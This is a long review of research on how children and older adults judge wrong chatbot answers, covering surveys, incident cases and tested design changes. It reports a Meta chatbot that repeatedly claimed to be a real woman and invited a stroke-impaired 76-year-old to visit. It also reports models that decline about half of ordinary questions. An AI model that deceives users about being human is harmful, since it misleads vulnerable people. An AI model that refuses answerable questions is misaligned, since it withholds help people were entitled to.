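*But it sounded confident* comes closest to testing this question. Participants judged accurate and inaccurate medical advice from a chatbot. They mostly agreed about the accurate advice, but their reactions to the inaccurate advice varied, and in some scenarios many people accepted it. The researchers found no sign that age influenced trust in the advice. This is evidence against a large age difference, but how far it applies to very old people depends on how many took part. The finding is also about how much people trusted the advice, not how well they could tell whether it was accurate.

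Other experiments include too few older people to be much help. In *Catch Me if You Search* (2025), 560 US adults evaluated chatbot responses that were genuine or contained minor or major hallucinations. The task is suitable for comparing age groups, but 66% of the participants were between 18 and 39.

*Persuasion at Play* (Borah, Mihalcea and Pérez-Rosas, 2025) compared people under 30 with people over 60. Participants decided whether to believe claims they read. In each age group, only two people read the claims with arguments for and against them written by a language model, and two saw the claims alone. The article reports higher accuracy for the younger participants in one passage and for the older ones in another. With so few people, one person's knowledge of the news could decide the result.

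Many larger studies of trust leave out the oldest people. *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models* (Cohn, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,530 participants from four generations. The oldest generation was aged 58 to 78, so the study included nobody as old as the eighty-year-old pharmacist. That age group also combined people still working with people who might have been retired for more than a decade.

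### Separating age from what comes with it

Even a well-designed comparison might find a difference between age groups that age did not cause, because older people today have, on average, less experience with chatbots. Pew Research Center's *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (2026) reports that in 2024, 12% of Americans aged 65 and over had used one, compared with 55% of those under 30.

In the trolley experiment, age is hard to separate from experience with language models, because only nine of the older adults had used one and only nine of the students had not. Tamura and colleagues found no effect of experience, but with so few exceptions in each group, they could barely have detected one. They acknowledge that the older adults may have been responding to something new to them rather than showing the effects of aging.

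*Age Variation Among US Adults' Social Media Experiences and Beliefs* distinguishes an *age effect*, which comes from growing older, from a *cohort effect*, which comes from being born at a particular time. The difference matters because experience can change quickly. In the survey it analyzes, people aged 50 to 74 were more likely than younger people to strongly agree that they found health falsehoods on social media hard to detect. This could be because of age-related difficulties or because these people grew up without the internet. A survey taken at one time can't distinguish the two.

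If the cause is mostly a cohort effect, today's forty-year-olds may have much less trouble with chatbots when they are eighty, and teaching could help older people now. Experience would help less if the cause is age itself. People who say that falsehoods are hard to detect do not necessarily fail to detect them, and saying so may reflect the caution that Sultan and colleagues found among older participants.

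Digital skill can affect how people respond to a false claim, even if they are good at recognizing one. *Digital divide in information verification among young seniors* cites a study of 6,068 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and France, in which older people were less likely to notice corrections of misinformation on social media or to make corrections themselves. Someone might suspect that a chatbot's answer about a product is wrong but not know how to open its sources or find the manufacturer's website.

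These experiments provide almost no evidence about people with memory problems. None of the participants in the trolley experiment had a history of dementia. The older adults in Florida completed a 90-minute online study and reasoned as well as students. The findings therefore apply much better to people like the retired pharmacist than to people like her neighbor with early dementia.

Repetition may be a problem for people with poor memory. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues suggest that the oldest people who followed the news closely may have done worse because they had seen more false stories, which then seemed familiar and therefore true. People generally keep their sense of familiarity as they age, even when other kinds of memory decline. The researchers did not test this explanation, but if it is right, a chatbot that repeated "four hours" throughout a conversation could especially mislead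 someone who later remembered the number but forgot that the leaflet had contradicted it.

Isolation may matter mostly because it gives people fewer chances to check a chatbot's answers. Someone who mentions an answer to a daughter or a friend may hear that it sounds wrong. Neither the Florida experiment nor the trolley experiment tested whether isolated people judged less well, but participants had to decide without help from family or friends, which is closer to living alone than to talking with relatives every day. An eighty-year-old whose daughter fills his pill box each week might be safer from a wrong answer about Halvorin than a forty-year-old with nobody to ask.

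## What surveys and reported incidents add

Experiments measure what people do with an answer a researcher has chosen, usually within an hour. Surveys reach far more people and cover the chatbots they use at home. They can show who uses chatbots, for what, and how much people say they trust them. They are much worse at measuring how often people believe false answers, because someone who believed one usually doesn't know it was false.

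### Children's use and trust

On 24 November 2026, the UK communications regulator Ofcom announced in *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* that children were more likely than adults to use chatbots. Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* reports that 81% of 11- to 17-year-olds had used chatbots in the previous six months, compared with 64% of adults. More than a third of the children who used chatbots did so daily.

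Children of the Digital Age's *How AI Chatbots Could Shape Children's Beliefs and Behaviour* (2026) attributes the same 81% to children aged 8 to 17. The narrower age range seems more likely, because Ofcom's earlier *Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation* (2026) put AI use among 8- to 17-year-olds at only 56% in May. However, the two surveys may have asked about different things.

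These figures measure use, not what the chatbots lead children to believe. Children of the Digital Age addresses that question by citing tests by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which held 180 conversations about hateful beliefs with ten AI systems. About one in thirty answers from mainstream systems was high-risk, and such answers became more likely as conversations went on. No children took part, so the tests can't show whether a child would have adopted any of these beliefs.

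*Talking to machines* (Herbert, Lister and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,950 children aged 10 to 17 in Australia for the country's online safety regulator in February and March 2026. It found that 78% had used an AI assistant such as ChatGPT. A third of the children who had used an assistant or an AI companion had asked for advice about their physical health.

Only 6% of these users reported that a chatbot had given them harmful advice. That figure leaves out any harmful advice the children didn't recognize. A child who took a second dose of Halvorin after four hours and felt fine would answer "no". Herbert and colleagues also warn that children may give answers they think are acceptable, or hide some of their use from their parents. The researchers recruited the children through parents who had joined an online survey panel, and these families may differ from others in ways that weighting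 can't correct.

A much larger survey by EU Kids Online (2026), a research network, covered 25,592 children aged 9 to 16 in 17 European countries between April and November 2025. In six of the countries, children who had used generative AI in the past month could tick their reasons for using it on a list. About 12% ticked that they trusted it more than other sources, from 2% in Croatia to 23% in Switzerland.

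The other 88% did not necessarily distrust it, since a child who believes everything a chatbot writes might tick only "to save time". The network suggests that younger children may be more inclined to trust AI, but its figures show no steady trend with age. The share was 13% at ages 9 and 10, 8% at 11 and 12, 10% at 13 and 14, and 13% at 15 and 16.

EU Kids Online also interviewed 244 teenagers aged 13 to 17, who generally considered AI reliable. A 17-year-old in Latvia thought that AI, unlike Wikipedia, "tries to verify the information", which is a misunderstanding of how language models work. A 13-year-old in the UK trusted ChatGPT because it was usually right and worked out the answer herself when it wasn't, which is sensible if she notices the errors.

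Some of these teenagers' questions were similar to the Halvorin example. A 16-year-old in Latvia asked how many ibuprofen tablets she could take in a day, and thought she would not have found the answer as quickly on Google. A 17-year-old in Malta asked a chatbot about pain in her chest, and it told her she would be fine. Others said they would ask a chatbot about a cold or a sprained finger but see a doctor about anything serious. To follow that rule, they need to know which symptoms are serious, and that may be what they are asking the chatbot.

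### Older adults' use and trust

In a February and March 2024 poll of 3,379 Americans aged 50 to 101, 74% said they would have very little or no trust in health information generated by AI, according to the University of Michigan's *Most older adults don’t trust AI-generated health information*.

The poll mostly recorded what people thought of a technology they hadn't tried. That summer, only 25% of Americans aged 50 to 64 and 12% of those aged 65 and over had ever used a chatbot, according to Pew Research Center. The poll is also almost three years old now.

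Use has grown quickly since then. Pew surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 and published the results in June. The percentages in the table are based on all adults in each age group, including those who never use chatbots.

| Age | Use chatbots | Use them for medical advice | Very or extremely confident using them | Read AI search summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 66% | 27% | 31% | 72% |
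| 30–49 | 61% | 25% | 23% | 68% |
| 50–64 | 42% | 17% | 12% | 59% |
| 65 and over | 23% | 11% | 6% | 38% |

Older adults are less likely to ask a chatbot for medical advice mainly because fewer of them use chatbots. Among chatbot users, about 48% of people aged 65 and over ask for medical advice, compared with 41% of those under 30 (the second column of percentages divided by the first). The difference may be due to chance, but these figures are not evidence that older users avoid medical questions.

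More people aged 65 and over read AI search summaries than use chatbots, and another 14% were not sure whether they had read one. Some older people may therefore read wrong answers without realizing that a language model wrote them.

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), the full account of the February survey, reports that most people who don't use chatbots gave possible inaccuracies as a reason. But the most common major reason was a lack of interest, given by six in ten, so non-use is a poor measure of distrust. Doubts about chatbots also don't protect non-users from mistakes in the AI summaries in search results.

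A later Pew survey asked 3,488 adults specifically about health in June 2026. The results appeared in August in Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026). According to Salud America!'s *Chatbot Diagnosis*, which quotes the Pew report, 34% of Americans use chatbots for at least one of eight health-related reasons, and adults under 50 are among the more likely to do so. Those reasons include understanding lab results and deciding whether to see a doctor, which some people might not have counted as "medical advice" in the February survey.

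Older adults may be catching up with younger people in using AI for health information. *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps*, from NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, reports that this use grew most among first-time users and people aged 45 and over. Forty-five is a low threshold for older adults, so people in their fifties may account for more of this growth than people in their eighties.

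### Why people use answers they say they distrust

Many people use chatbots for health information without trusting it. In a Gallup poll reported by PBS, only about a third of adults who had recently used AI this way strongly or somewhat trusted its accuracy. Yet in the June survey reported by Pew Research Center, nearly everyone who used chatbots for health information found it helpful, and about half found it really helpful.

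These results are compatible because people can find an answer helpful for being quick, clear and calming, even if it is inaccurate. People also rate answers without knowing whether they are right, much as the French pupils described earlier rated most vague replies as useful.

Convenience is another reason. In the same survey, Pew Research Center found that 28% of US adults used chatbots partly to get health information quickly, 22% because they were free or cheap, and 18% to ask about something they were uncomfortable discussing. If a man wakes at three in the morning and can't remember when he can take more Halvorin, he may follow a chatbot's answer even if he doubts it, because the pharmacy is closed and he has thrown the leaflet away.

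The form of the question also affects the answers. When a pollster asks about "AI-generated health information" as a category, a person can easily say no. At home, the same person sees a sentence about a specific medicine, often at the top of a familiar search page, and may not think of it as AI-generated. Even if she does, she can't tell from her general doubt whether "four hours" is one of the errors.

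Stated trust is still somewhat useful, since Yazan and colleagues found that people who trust chatbots more are less likely to check their answers. But the trolley experiment suggested that it poorly predicts what a particular person will do with a particular answer.

It is also unclear whether trust leads to use or use leads to trust. Healthcare Dive describes a Pew survey in which 45% of people who often got health information from chatbots rated it highly accurate, compared with 13% of those who did so sometimes or rarely. Frequent users may trust chatbots because they have had good experiences, or they may have become frequent users because they already trusted them. Repeated use could also make people more trusting without making them better at noticing errors. Fierce Healthcare's *US adults still turn to providers for accurate health information* dates the survey to a single week in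 October. Following the same people over time would better separate these explanations.

### Confidence in spotting errors

In October 2025, Oxford University Press published a survey of 2,000 UK pupils aged 13 to 18. *Teaching the AI-native generation* (Tomescu, 2025) reports that 47% felt confident identifying accurate AI-generated information, 32% said they couldn't tell whether it was true, and 21% were unsure.

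News coverage presented these answers as a finding about ability. BBC's *Pupils struggle to spot untrue AI content* states that just over half of the pupils found it difficult to tell whether content was true, which appears to combine the 32% with the 21%. But *One in three secondary pupils say they struggle to spot AI content* (Maskery, 2025) describes the 21% as unsure whether they could tell, which is different from finding it difficult. The survey also relied on pupils' judgments of themselves and did not test them, so some of the confident pupils may be bad at spotting false content, and some of the doubtful ones may be careful readers who know how hard it is.

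Ofcom came closer to measuring skill by asking teenagers how confident they were and then testing them. In its May 2026 research, 52% of teenagers were confident that they could recognize AI-generated content, but a quarter of those teenagers then failed to identify an AI-generated image. If the test covered every confident teenager, about 13% of all the teenagers surveyed were confident but failed it.

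The test is limited as evidence about chatbots. Ofcom's summary doesn't give the failure rate for teenagers who were not confident, so readers can't tell whether confidence was related to skill. Recognizing an AI-generated picture is also a different task from recognizing a false statement. A teenager might know that a chatbot wrote "wait at least four hours" without knowing that the number is wrong.

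Confidence doesn't seem to grow steadily with experience either. Our Safer Schools (2026), a UK online safety service, reports from the same research that 56% of 13- to 15-year-olds were confident, compared with 47% of 16- to 17-year-olds. The service treats the younger teenagers' confidence as unearned, but showing this would require test results for each age group. The older teenagers may have become more cautious or met more convincing fakes.

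Ofcom also asked teenagers who use AI how much they would trust a news article written by AI. Forty percent would trust it at least as much as one written by a human, and 43% would trust it less. Ofcom's *Children's media literacy report 2025* (2025) introduced the question, with "more", "less" and "the same amount" as answers. A teenager who trusts no news could truthfully choose "the same amount", so the 40% includes an unknown number of skeptics.

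People may also describe the habits they think they should have. *Google survey finds UK teens use AI weekly, still trust parents* (Rojas, 2026) reports that in a Google survey of more than 6,000 UK teenagers, 77% said they always or often stopped to consider whether they could trust what they found online. Google has an interest in presenting its young users as careful. Even if the answers are truthful, a pupil can consider whether to trust something and still be wrong, as the Estonian pupils often were.

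Low confidence is just as hard to interpret in older adults. In the Michigan poll, 20% of people aged 50 and over had little or no confidence that they could spot false health information. The share was higher among those who rated their memory, physical health or mental health as fair or poor. These people may be less able to spot errors, which would matter because they probably need health information more often. But self-doubt can also lead a person to ask a pharmacist, and the poll didn't test which of these people would have been misled.

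### The man who replaced salt with bromide

Accounts of individual incidents can connect a wrong answer to what somebody did next, which surveys rarely do. In August 2025, the doctors Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk published *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* in a journal of clinical cases. Their patient, a 60-year-old man, came to a hospital believing his neighbor was poisoning him. He became increasingly paranoid and began to hallucinate, and the doctors held him for psychiatric treatment against his will.

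Tests found 1,700 milligrams of bromide per liter of blood, more than 200 times the upper end of the normal range. When the man had improved, he explained that he had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and wanted to remove chloride from his diet. He said that after consulting ChatGPT, he had spent three months using sodium bromide, which he bought online, in place of table salt. He spent three weeks in the hospital and recovered.

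The blood test documents the poisoning, but ChatGPT's part in it is less certain because the doctors had only the man's account and never saw his conversation. They inferred from the dates that he had used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide and a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know.

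If the man got a similar answer, it was partly true. Bromide can replace chloride in some chemical uses, such as cleaning, but not in food. A search for whether bromide can replace chloride could therefore have confirmed the answer, which would have made the mistake hard to catch. The man had also studied nutrition at college, which may have made him more willing to experiment on himself. Since bromide builds up in the body over weeks, he would have noticed nothing wrong after his first meals.

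OpenAI told reporters that, under its terms of use, ChatGPT is not intended for treating health conditions. The case report describes no change to the product. OpenAI released GPT-5 in the same month and promoted it as better at health questions, but there is no evidence that this man's illness prompted any of the improvements.

### The coin and the live plug

In December 2021, a ten-year-old American girl asked Alexa, the assistant in her family's Amazon speaker, for a challenge. Alexa told her to plug a phone charger halfway into a wall socket and touch a penny to the exposed prongs. This can cause a violent electric shock or a fire. Her mother, Kristin Livdahl, described the exchange on Twitter, and the BBC and other news organizations reported it.

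The girl didn't do what Alexa suggested. Livdahl, her mother, was in the room and shouted at the speaker, and the girl said afterward that she was too smart to try something like that. Amazon acknowledged the error, so there is little doubt about what Alexa said. It is an inference that the girl might have followed the suggestion if she had been alone, and her remark is evidence against it.

Alexa took the text of the challenge from a web page about a craze that had spread on TikTok, and it named the website. This was a retrieval error by an older kind of assistant, not a hallucination by a language model. The system matched the word "challenge" to a page without checking whether the activity was safe for a child. A chatbot with web search could make a similar mistake by repeating an instruction from a page and leaving out the warning that accompanied it.

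The spoken answer was also hard to check, because the girl would have had to find the page on another device to see what else it contained. She and her mother had been doing harmless physical challenges from a teacher's videos, so she had reason to expect another one. Amazon told the BBC that it had acted quickly to fix the error, but it didn't say publicly whether it had blocked this one answer or changed how Alexa chose answers for children.

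### The chatbot that claimed to be a real woman

Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man in New Jersey, exchanged romantic messages on Facebook Messenger with "Big sis Billie", a chatbot made by Meta. The chatbot's messages repeatedly stated that it was a real woman, invited him to visit and gave an address in New York. In March 2025 he set out in the dark to catch a train. He fell near a parking lot, injured his head and neck, and died three days later. Jeff Horwitz of Reuters published the story that August, after the family shared the messages.

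The messages document the false statements, and his family described trying to stop him from going. He probably made the trip because of the invitation. The connection with his death is less direct, since he could have fallen on the way to meet a real friend. We also can't know whether he would have stayed at home if the chatbot had told him it was a computer program.

A stroke years earlier had impaired his thinking, and he had recently got lost in his own neighborhood. He had tried to check whether she was real, but he asked only the chatbot. A notice in the chat stated that AI generated the messages, but a long series of personal messages stated the opposite, and the chat showed a blue check mark, which many people associate with a verified identity. His wife and daughter gave him good reasons to doubt the invitation, so contact with family was not enough in his case.

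Meta declined to comment to Reuters on his death. After questions from Reuters, the company removed passages from its internal rules that had allowed chatbots to have romantic conversations with children, a change that would not have helped a 76-year-old. Horwitz found that the rules did not forbid chatbots from claiming to be real people, and that four months after the death, Big sis Billie was still flirting with users and suggesting meetings in person.

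### What single cases can prove

The bromide and Meta cases are good evidence that wrong information from a chatbot can contribute to serious harm. The coin case shows that an assistant can give a child a dangerous instruction, but not that the child will follow it. One well-documented case is enough to show that something is possible, and it can reveal a failure that no test covered. For example, a test of factual accuracy might never include the question of whether the chatbot is a person.

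Such stories can't show how common the harm is, however many there are, because nobody has counted the harmless cases. Roughly 90 million American adults, or 34%, use chatbots for health. If one in a million of them had been seriously poisoned, there would be about 90 cases, and if one in ten thousand had, there would be about 9,000. A single published report is compatible with either rate, because doctors may not ask patients about chatbots, and most don't write up their patients for a journal. Journalists choose stories because they are unusual.

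The cases can't show that age was the cause either. The 60-year-old had no history of mental illness, and the doctors reported no memory problem that would explain his decision. A healthy 30-year-old with the same ideas about salt might have done the same. The ten-year-old rejected the instruction. The effects of Wongbandue's stroke explain his case more directly than his age does. Many people of 76 would have recognized that they were talking to a chatbot, and a similar brain injury might have kept a much younger person from recognizing it.

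## Which design responses have been tested

A developer can try to make a model guess less, change what people see beside its answers, or change the product for users of a certain age. Researchers have mostly measured what models write or what people say they would do, and less often whether a change helps anyone catch a false answer. Most changes also have drawbacks, such as removing right answers along with wrong ones.

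### Telling the model what a wrong answer costs

To stop tests from rewarding guesses, Kalai and colleagues propose *open rubrics*, which state in the question how the test scores errors. A test can discourage guessing by deducting points for errors or by giving partial credit for "I don't know." If a correct answer earns 1 point, either a 3-point penalty for errors or 75% credit for "I don't know" makes a guess worthwhile only when the model is more than 75% confident.

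The same model can guess freely on an exam and hold back on a medical question if each question states the penalty for a wrong answer, but it can't adjust to a penalty that appears only in the scoring.

The researchers tested this in February 2026 on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using all 4,326 questions in SimpleQA. They wanted to know whether a method that reduces hallucinations would also raise a model's score, since developers are more likely to adopt a method that does. The method had three steps:

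1. The model answers the question twice, independently.
2. The same model judges whether the two answers agree.
3. If they agree, the system gives the first answer. If not, it replies "I don't know".

The table shows results for questions that included no information about scoring. The percentages of wrong answers are approximate because they come from subtracting one published score from another.

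| Model | Right, no check | Right, with check | Wrong, no check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers from three of the models and one third of those from Claude. But it also removed some right answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it for all four models.

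With open rubrics, the check raised every model's score. When the penalty for an error, stated in the question, was 1, the gains ranged from 0.03 points per question for Claude to 0.12 for GPT-5. When the stated penalty was zero, abstaining was pointless, so the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers instead. Accuracy then rose by one or two percentage points.

Stating the penalty in the question helped even without the check. When the penalty was 1, stating it raised Grok 4's score per question from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18.

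Open rubrics can also change which model scores higher. On ordinary questions, o4-mini got 20.6% right and GPT-5-mini 16.0%, although o4-mini gave more than three times as many wrong answers. With an instruction to always make a best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%. GPT-5-mini had scored lower on the ordinary questions because it abstained on some that it could have answered correctly.

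The results were much worse at penalties of 3 and 9, where all four models scored below zero without the check and would have done better by never answering. A penalty of 9 means that a model should answer only when it is more than 90% confident, and a score below zero at that penalty means that fewer than 90% of the answers it gave were right. The models generally abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. A person could type "answer only if you are at least 90% sure" before asking about a medicine, but these results are a reason not to rely on that instruction. Newer models have since replaced all four and may follow it better.

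The check also fails when a model strongly favors a wrong answer. The Halvorin model gave "four" a probability of 50%, "six" 30% and "eight", the correct answer, 15%. If it drew two answers from these probabilities, both would be "four" 25% of the time, both "six" 9% and both "eight" about 2%. The user would see a wrong interval about 34% of the time instead of 85%. But about 94% of the answers that passed the check would be wrong, and users might trust an answer more if they knew it had passed.

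The check takes more time and money because the model has to produce two answers and a comparison for each question. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question, so a good score with open rubrics doesn't guarantee that a chatbot will behave well at home. A developer would still have to decide how cautious the chatbot should be when the user gives no instruction.

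### When a chatbot declines too often

In *KGHaluBench*, Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026) measured how often 25 models abstained from answering and how often they were wrong. The researchers picked people, businesses, paintings and other subjects at random from Wikidata, a public database, and asked the models for a short overview of each subject that included three specific facts.

A comparison of two small models shows how abstaining can reduce wrong answers. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each gave an overview that fit the subject 38.8% of the time. On the remaining questions, Llama often declined to answer, while Gemma almost always answered. As a result, 30.0% of Llama's replies described the subject wrongly, compared with 58.7% of Gemma's.

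Other models declined so often that people might stop using them. GPT-oss-20B declined 56% of the questions, and GPT-5 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half. GPT-5 declined only 10%, yet it missed the subject in a similar share of its attempts (8.2%, against 7.7% for GPT-5 Mini). The larger model could answer many more questions at a similar level of risk, probably because it contained more knowledge. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates matter less than the trade-off.

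How much credit a model should get for declining to answer is a matter of judgment. In this test, each question was worth three points and declining earned one. A model that declined every question would score about 33%, higher than six of the 25 models did. Kalai and colleagues state the credit for declining in the question itself, so they don't have to choose one value for every situation.

To reduce the drawbacks of declining to answer, Robertson and colleagues suggest *constructive abstention*, in which the reply also helps the user find reliable information. A chatbot asked about Halvorin might reply that it doesn't know the interval, that the leaflet in the box gives it, and that a pharmacist can confirm it. The man who has thrown away his leaflet would find this more useful than a bare refusal. The chatbot could tell a six-year-old to ask a grown-up.

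The researchers did not test the idea. A test would need to record whether people follow the advice, because some might ask another chatbot that will guess. The advice also has to be correct, since a model could hallucinate the manufacturer's web address.

### Source labels and a reminder to check

A company can change a chat tool's interface without retraining the model, though this doesn't make the model more accurate. Yu, Chen and colleagues tested two additions to the interface with 200 Chinese adults aged 60 and over in 2025, in *Effects of a Safety User Interface Bundle on Verification Intentions*. The participants came from community centers, clinic waiting rooms and WeChat messaging groups. Their average age was about 68, and 40% had used an AI chat tool before. About a third completed the survey with help from a relative or an interviewer, so the study reached some people who would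 struggle with the websites where researchers often recruit.

Each person looked at screenshots of two chatbot conversations, one about a travel or service decision and one about poor sleep and tiredness. Half saw only the question and the answer. The other half also saw labels for two or three sources under the answer, and a short message. The message said the answer might be incomplete or unsuitable for them, and recommended checking authoritative sources and, where appropriate, asking a professional.

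| Measure | Ordinary screen | With labels and reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Intention to verify (1–7) | 4.41 | 4.72 |
| Intention to rely on the answer (1–7) | 5.03 | 4.97 |
| Perceived trustworthiness (1–7) | 5.39 | 5.20 |
| Understanding of the answer (0–8) | 6.32 | 6.33 |
| Opened the source information | 27% | 42% |

People who saw the additions were significantly more inclined to verify the answers and found them slightly, but significantly, less trustworthy. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much they intended to rely on the answers. They also did not differ significantly in how many people opened the source information, once the researchers had adjusted for education and other characteristics. The adjustment was needed because 30% of the group with the additions had been to college, compared with 14% of the other group.

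The trial doesn't show that the additions helped anyone catch a mistake, because the answers contained none. Extra doubt about a correct answer can even be harmful if people then rely on it too little. Yu and colleagues also report an improvement in what they call trust calibration, but they calculated it by subtracting people's intention to verify from their intention to rely. That measures caution, not whether people's trust matched the system's reliability. Giving some participants an answer with an error, such as a wrong dosing interval, would have tested whether they could tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

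The source labels were also generic, such as "authoritative source A", and none identified a real publication that a person could compare with the answer. The screens were static, so participants couldn't ask a follow-up question. Some people opened a short panel of source information below the survey questions, but that takes much less effort than reading a leaflet or calling a pharmacist.

People may also have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted, because the message recommended checking authoritative sources and asking professionals, and the survey then asked whether people intended to do so. Separately, 15% of the people who saw the ordinary screen reported a source prompt that wasn't there.

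Participants in the trial understood the answers equally well with and without the additions, found the screens equally easy to use, and reported no more mental effort. The effect on their intention to verify the answers was about the same for people with weak and strong digital skills. A company therefore has little reason to fear that a short, clearly worded reminder will confuse older users. It is unknown whether people would still notice the reminder after seeing it every day for a month.

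Real sources can help somewhat. In an experiment with a fictional chatbot called Theta, they helped when the chatbot was wrong, but most people never clicked on one. If Yu and colleagues repeated their trial with real links, they could test whether the reminder gets more people to click.

### Labels that show confidence

A chatbot could also show how likely its answer is to be right, so that people know when to check. Warren, Eser and colleagues studied this idea in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), using interviews, a survey and a large experiment. Most of the team worked at Meta during the research.

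In one interview study, all eight participants, aged 16 to 29, wanted to know how confident a chatbot was but disagreed about what a figure such as 85% would mean. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One person assumed that high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. People who read the figure this way could check answers less. Several participants switched between meanings during the same interview.

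In the survey of 1,000 American adults who use AI at least monthly, 79% considered it important to know when a chatbot was unsure about health or medical advice, and only 39 people said they never verified its answers. The respondents appeared much more careful than the participants in the Theta experiment, so their wish for a safety feature doesn't show that people would use one.

The experiment had 5,151 participants, all American adults who used generative AI at least monthly. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about caring for a houseplant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong. The wrong medical answer gave five times the correct starting dose. The screenshot had either no indicator, source icons, a label of high or low confidence, a percentage, or source icons with a sentence that expressed confidence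 or doubt.

People were bad at telling right answers from wrong ones. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the accuracy of right answers at 3.78 on average and wrong answers at 3.63. Some people also saw a confidence indicator, which the researchers had set to high or low regardless of whether the answer was right. Those who saw high confidence gave an average rating of 3.77, compared with 3.62 for those who saw low confidence, so the indicator affected ratings about as much as correctness did.

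Whether such a label helps therefore depends on how well it tracks accuracy. A reliable label would gently push people in the right direction, as happened when Steyvers and colleagues matched the wording of answers to a model's real confidence, but an unreliable one would mislead them just as much. The models that scored below zero in the open-rubric experiment were overconfident on hard questions, so a company shouldn't simply print the confidence its model reports.

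Participants also rated medical answers as less accurate than the others, but they were no better at telling right medical answers from wrong ones. This general caution might have stopped one person from taking the excessive dose and another from following correct advice.

Once Warren and colleagues told participants whether the answer had been right, the type of indicator no longer affected how much they trusted the chatbot, while the answer's correctness had a very large effect. Trust fell further when the chatbot had shown high confidence than when it had shown low confidence. The researchers suggest that developers should prefer labels that understate confidence, since people react more strongly to a confident error than to a hesitant right answer. At home, nobody tells people whether the answer was right, so they may have only their first impression to rely on when deciding whether to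 take another dose.

In the interviews, people wanted to see the exact sentence supporting a claim beside it, because opening and searching a whole page took too much effort. If the quotation came directly from the Halvorin leaflet, a reader could compare its "eight hours" with the chatbot's "four hours" without leaving the screen. The experiment didn't test this design.

### The explanations and tone that older adults prefer

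Voice assistants can't include links in spoken answers, so older users often have to judge an answer by the explanation it gives. In *Sometimes You Need Facts, and Sometimes a Hug*, Mathur, Zubatiy and colleagues (2026) asked 23 older adults to react to storyboards in which a fictional assistant explained its reminders and emergency alerts. Which explanations they valued depended on how risky the situation was. They also treated explanations as part of a conversation, and some couples liked the idea that explanations might show them each other's daily routines.

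These preferences are useful to designers, but an explanation that people like doesn't necessarily help them notice an error. Mathur, Rahman and Desai (2026), in *Who wants to be nagged by AI?*, came closer to addressing this problem by testing tone. They recruited 70 Americans aged 60 to 83 to watch storyboards featuring Robin, a fictional voice assistant. Robin spoke warmly to half of them and bluntly to the other half. When reminding someone to take out the trash, the warm Robin explained that it "seemed like a good moment", while the blunt one said it was "obvious you haven't taken it out".

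People who heard the warm version gave it a median trust rating of 3.75 out of 5, compared with 3.35 for the blunt version. They also said they would rely on it more, but they didn't consider it more intelligent. In emergencies, the difference in trust was no longer statistically significant, perhaps because people cared more about clear information than about kindness.

Mathur and colleagues found that an assistant's tone can change how much people trust it without changing how competent they think it is. This is concerning because developers could make a chatbot more trusted without making it more accurate. However, the researchers did not vary whether the assistant, Robin, was right, so the experiment does not show that an agreeable assistant gains trust regardless of its accuracy. To show that warmth leads older adults to accept false answers, researchers would have to give both versions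 of Robin the same errors.

Even the effect on trust is uncertain. *The Differential Effects of Agreeableness and Extraversion on Older Adults' Perceptions* (Mathur, Rahman and Desai, 2026) compares four groups totalling 140 people. Two of the groups appear to be the same 70 people as in the earlier study, and the two new groups heard a version of the assistant, Robin, that was either outgoing or reserved. The four groups differed in how empathetic and likeable they found Robin, but there was no statistically significant difference in trust. Participants found the blunt version less likeable than each of the other three, so the earlier result may partly reflect dislike of an insulting assistant rather than the appeal of a warm one.

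The information Robin used in its explanations had a clearer effect. Some explanations referred to what the person had told Robin in the past, and others to what sensors in the home were detecting at that moment. In emergencies, people rated the sensor-based explanations higher for trust, reliance and satisfaction. For routine reminders, the two kinds did about equally well.

People can check explanations based on sensors more easily, though the experiment didn't measure this advantage. If an assistant tells a person that the stove is on, she can go and look, whereas hearing that she usually cooks at six tells her why it spoke but gives her no evidence about the stove. A good explanation of an answer about medicine would likewise direct her to something within reach, such as the line on the box that says how long to wait between doses.

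Neither experiment had a younger comparison group, and both used ratings of an imaginary assistant, so they can't show that older people respond to tone more than others do.

### Chatbots and rules for children

A chatbot built for children can use simpler language, cover fewer subjects and avoid unsuitable content, but these changes do not make its answers more accurate. The chatbot in *Ask Me Anything*, which 63 American pupils tried in 2023, did all three and still gave a doubtful answer.

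With every question, the designers told OpenAI's model that it was an expert on the chosen subject talking to a pupil of a given age, and that it should decline anything off the subject. The first model they tried, GPT-3.5 Turbo, didn't reliably follow these instructions. When it was set to astronomy and asked for red fruits, it replied that it could discuss only astronomy, but then listed apples, strawberries, cherries and raspberries. The designers switched to an older model that kept to the subject.

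They also wanted creative responses, so they chose a setting that varies the model's wording by making less probable words more likely to appear. This can make a story livelier, but it can also make details such as dates less reliable. Their stated aims were content suited to the child's age, answers that stayed on the subject, and a simple, fun screen, and did not include accuracy.

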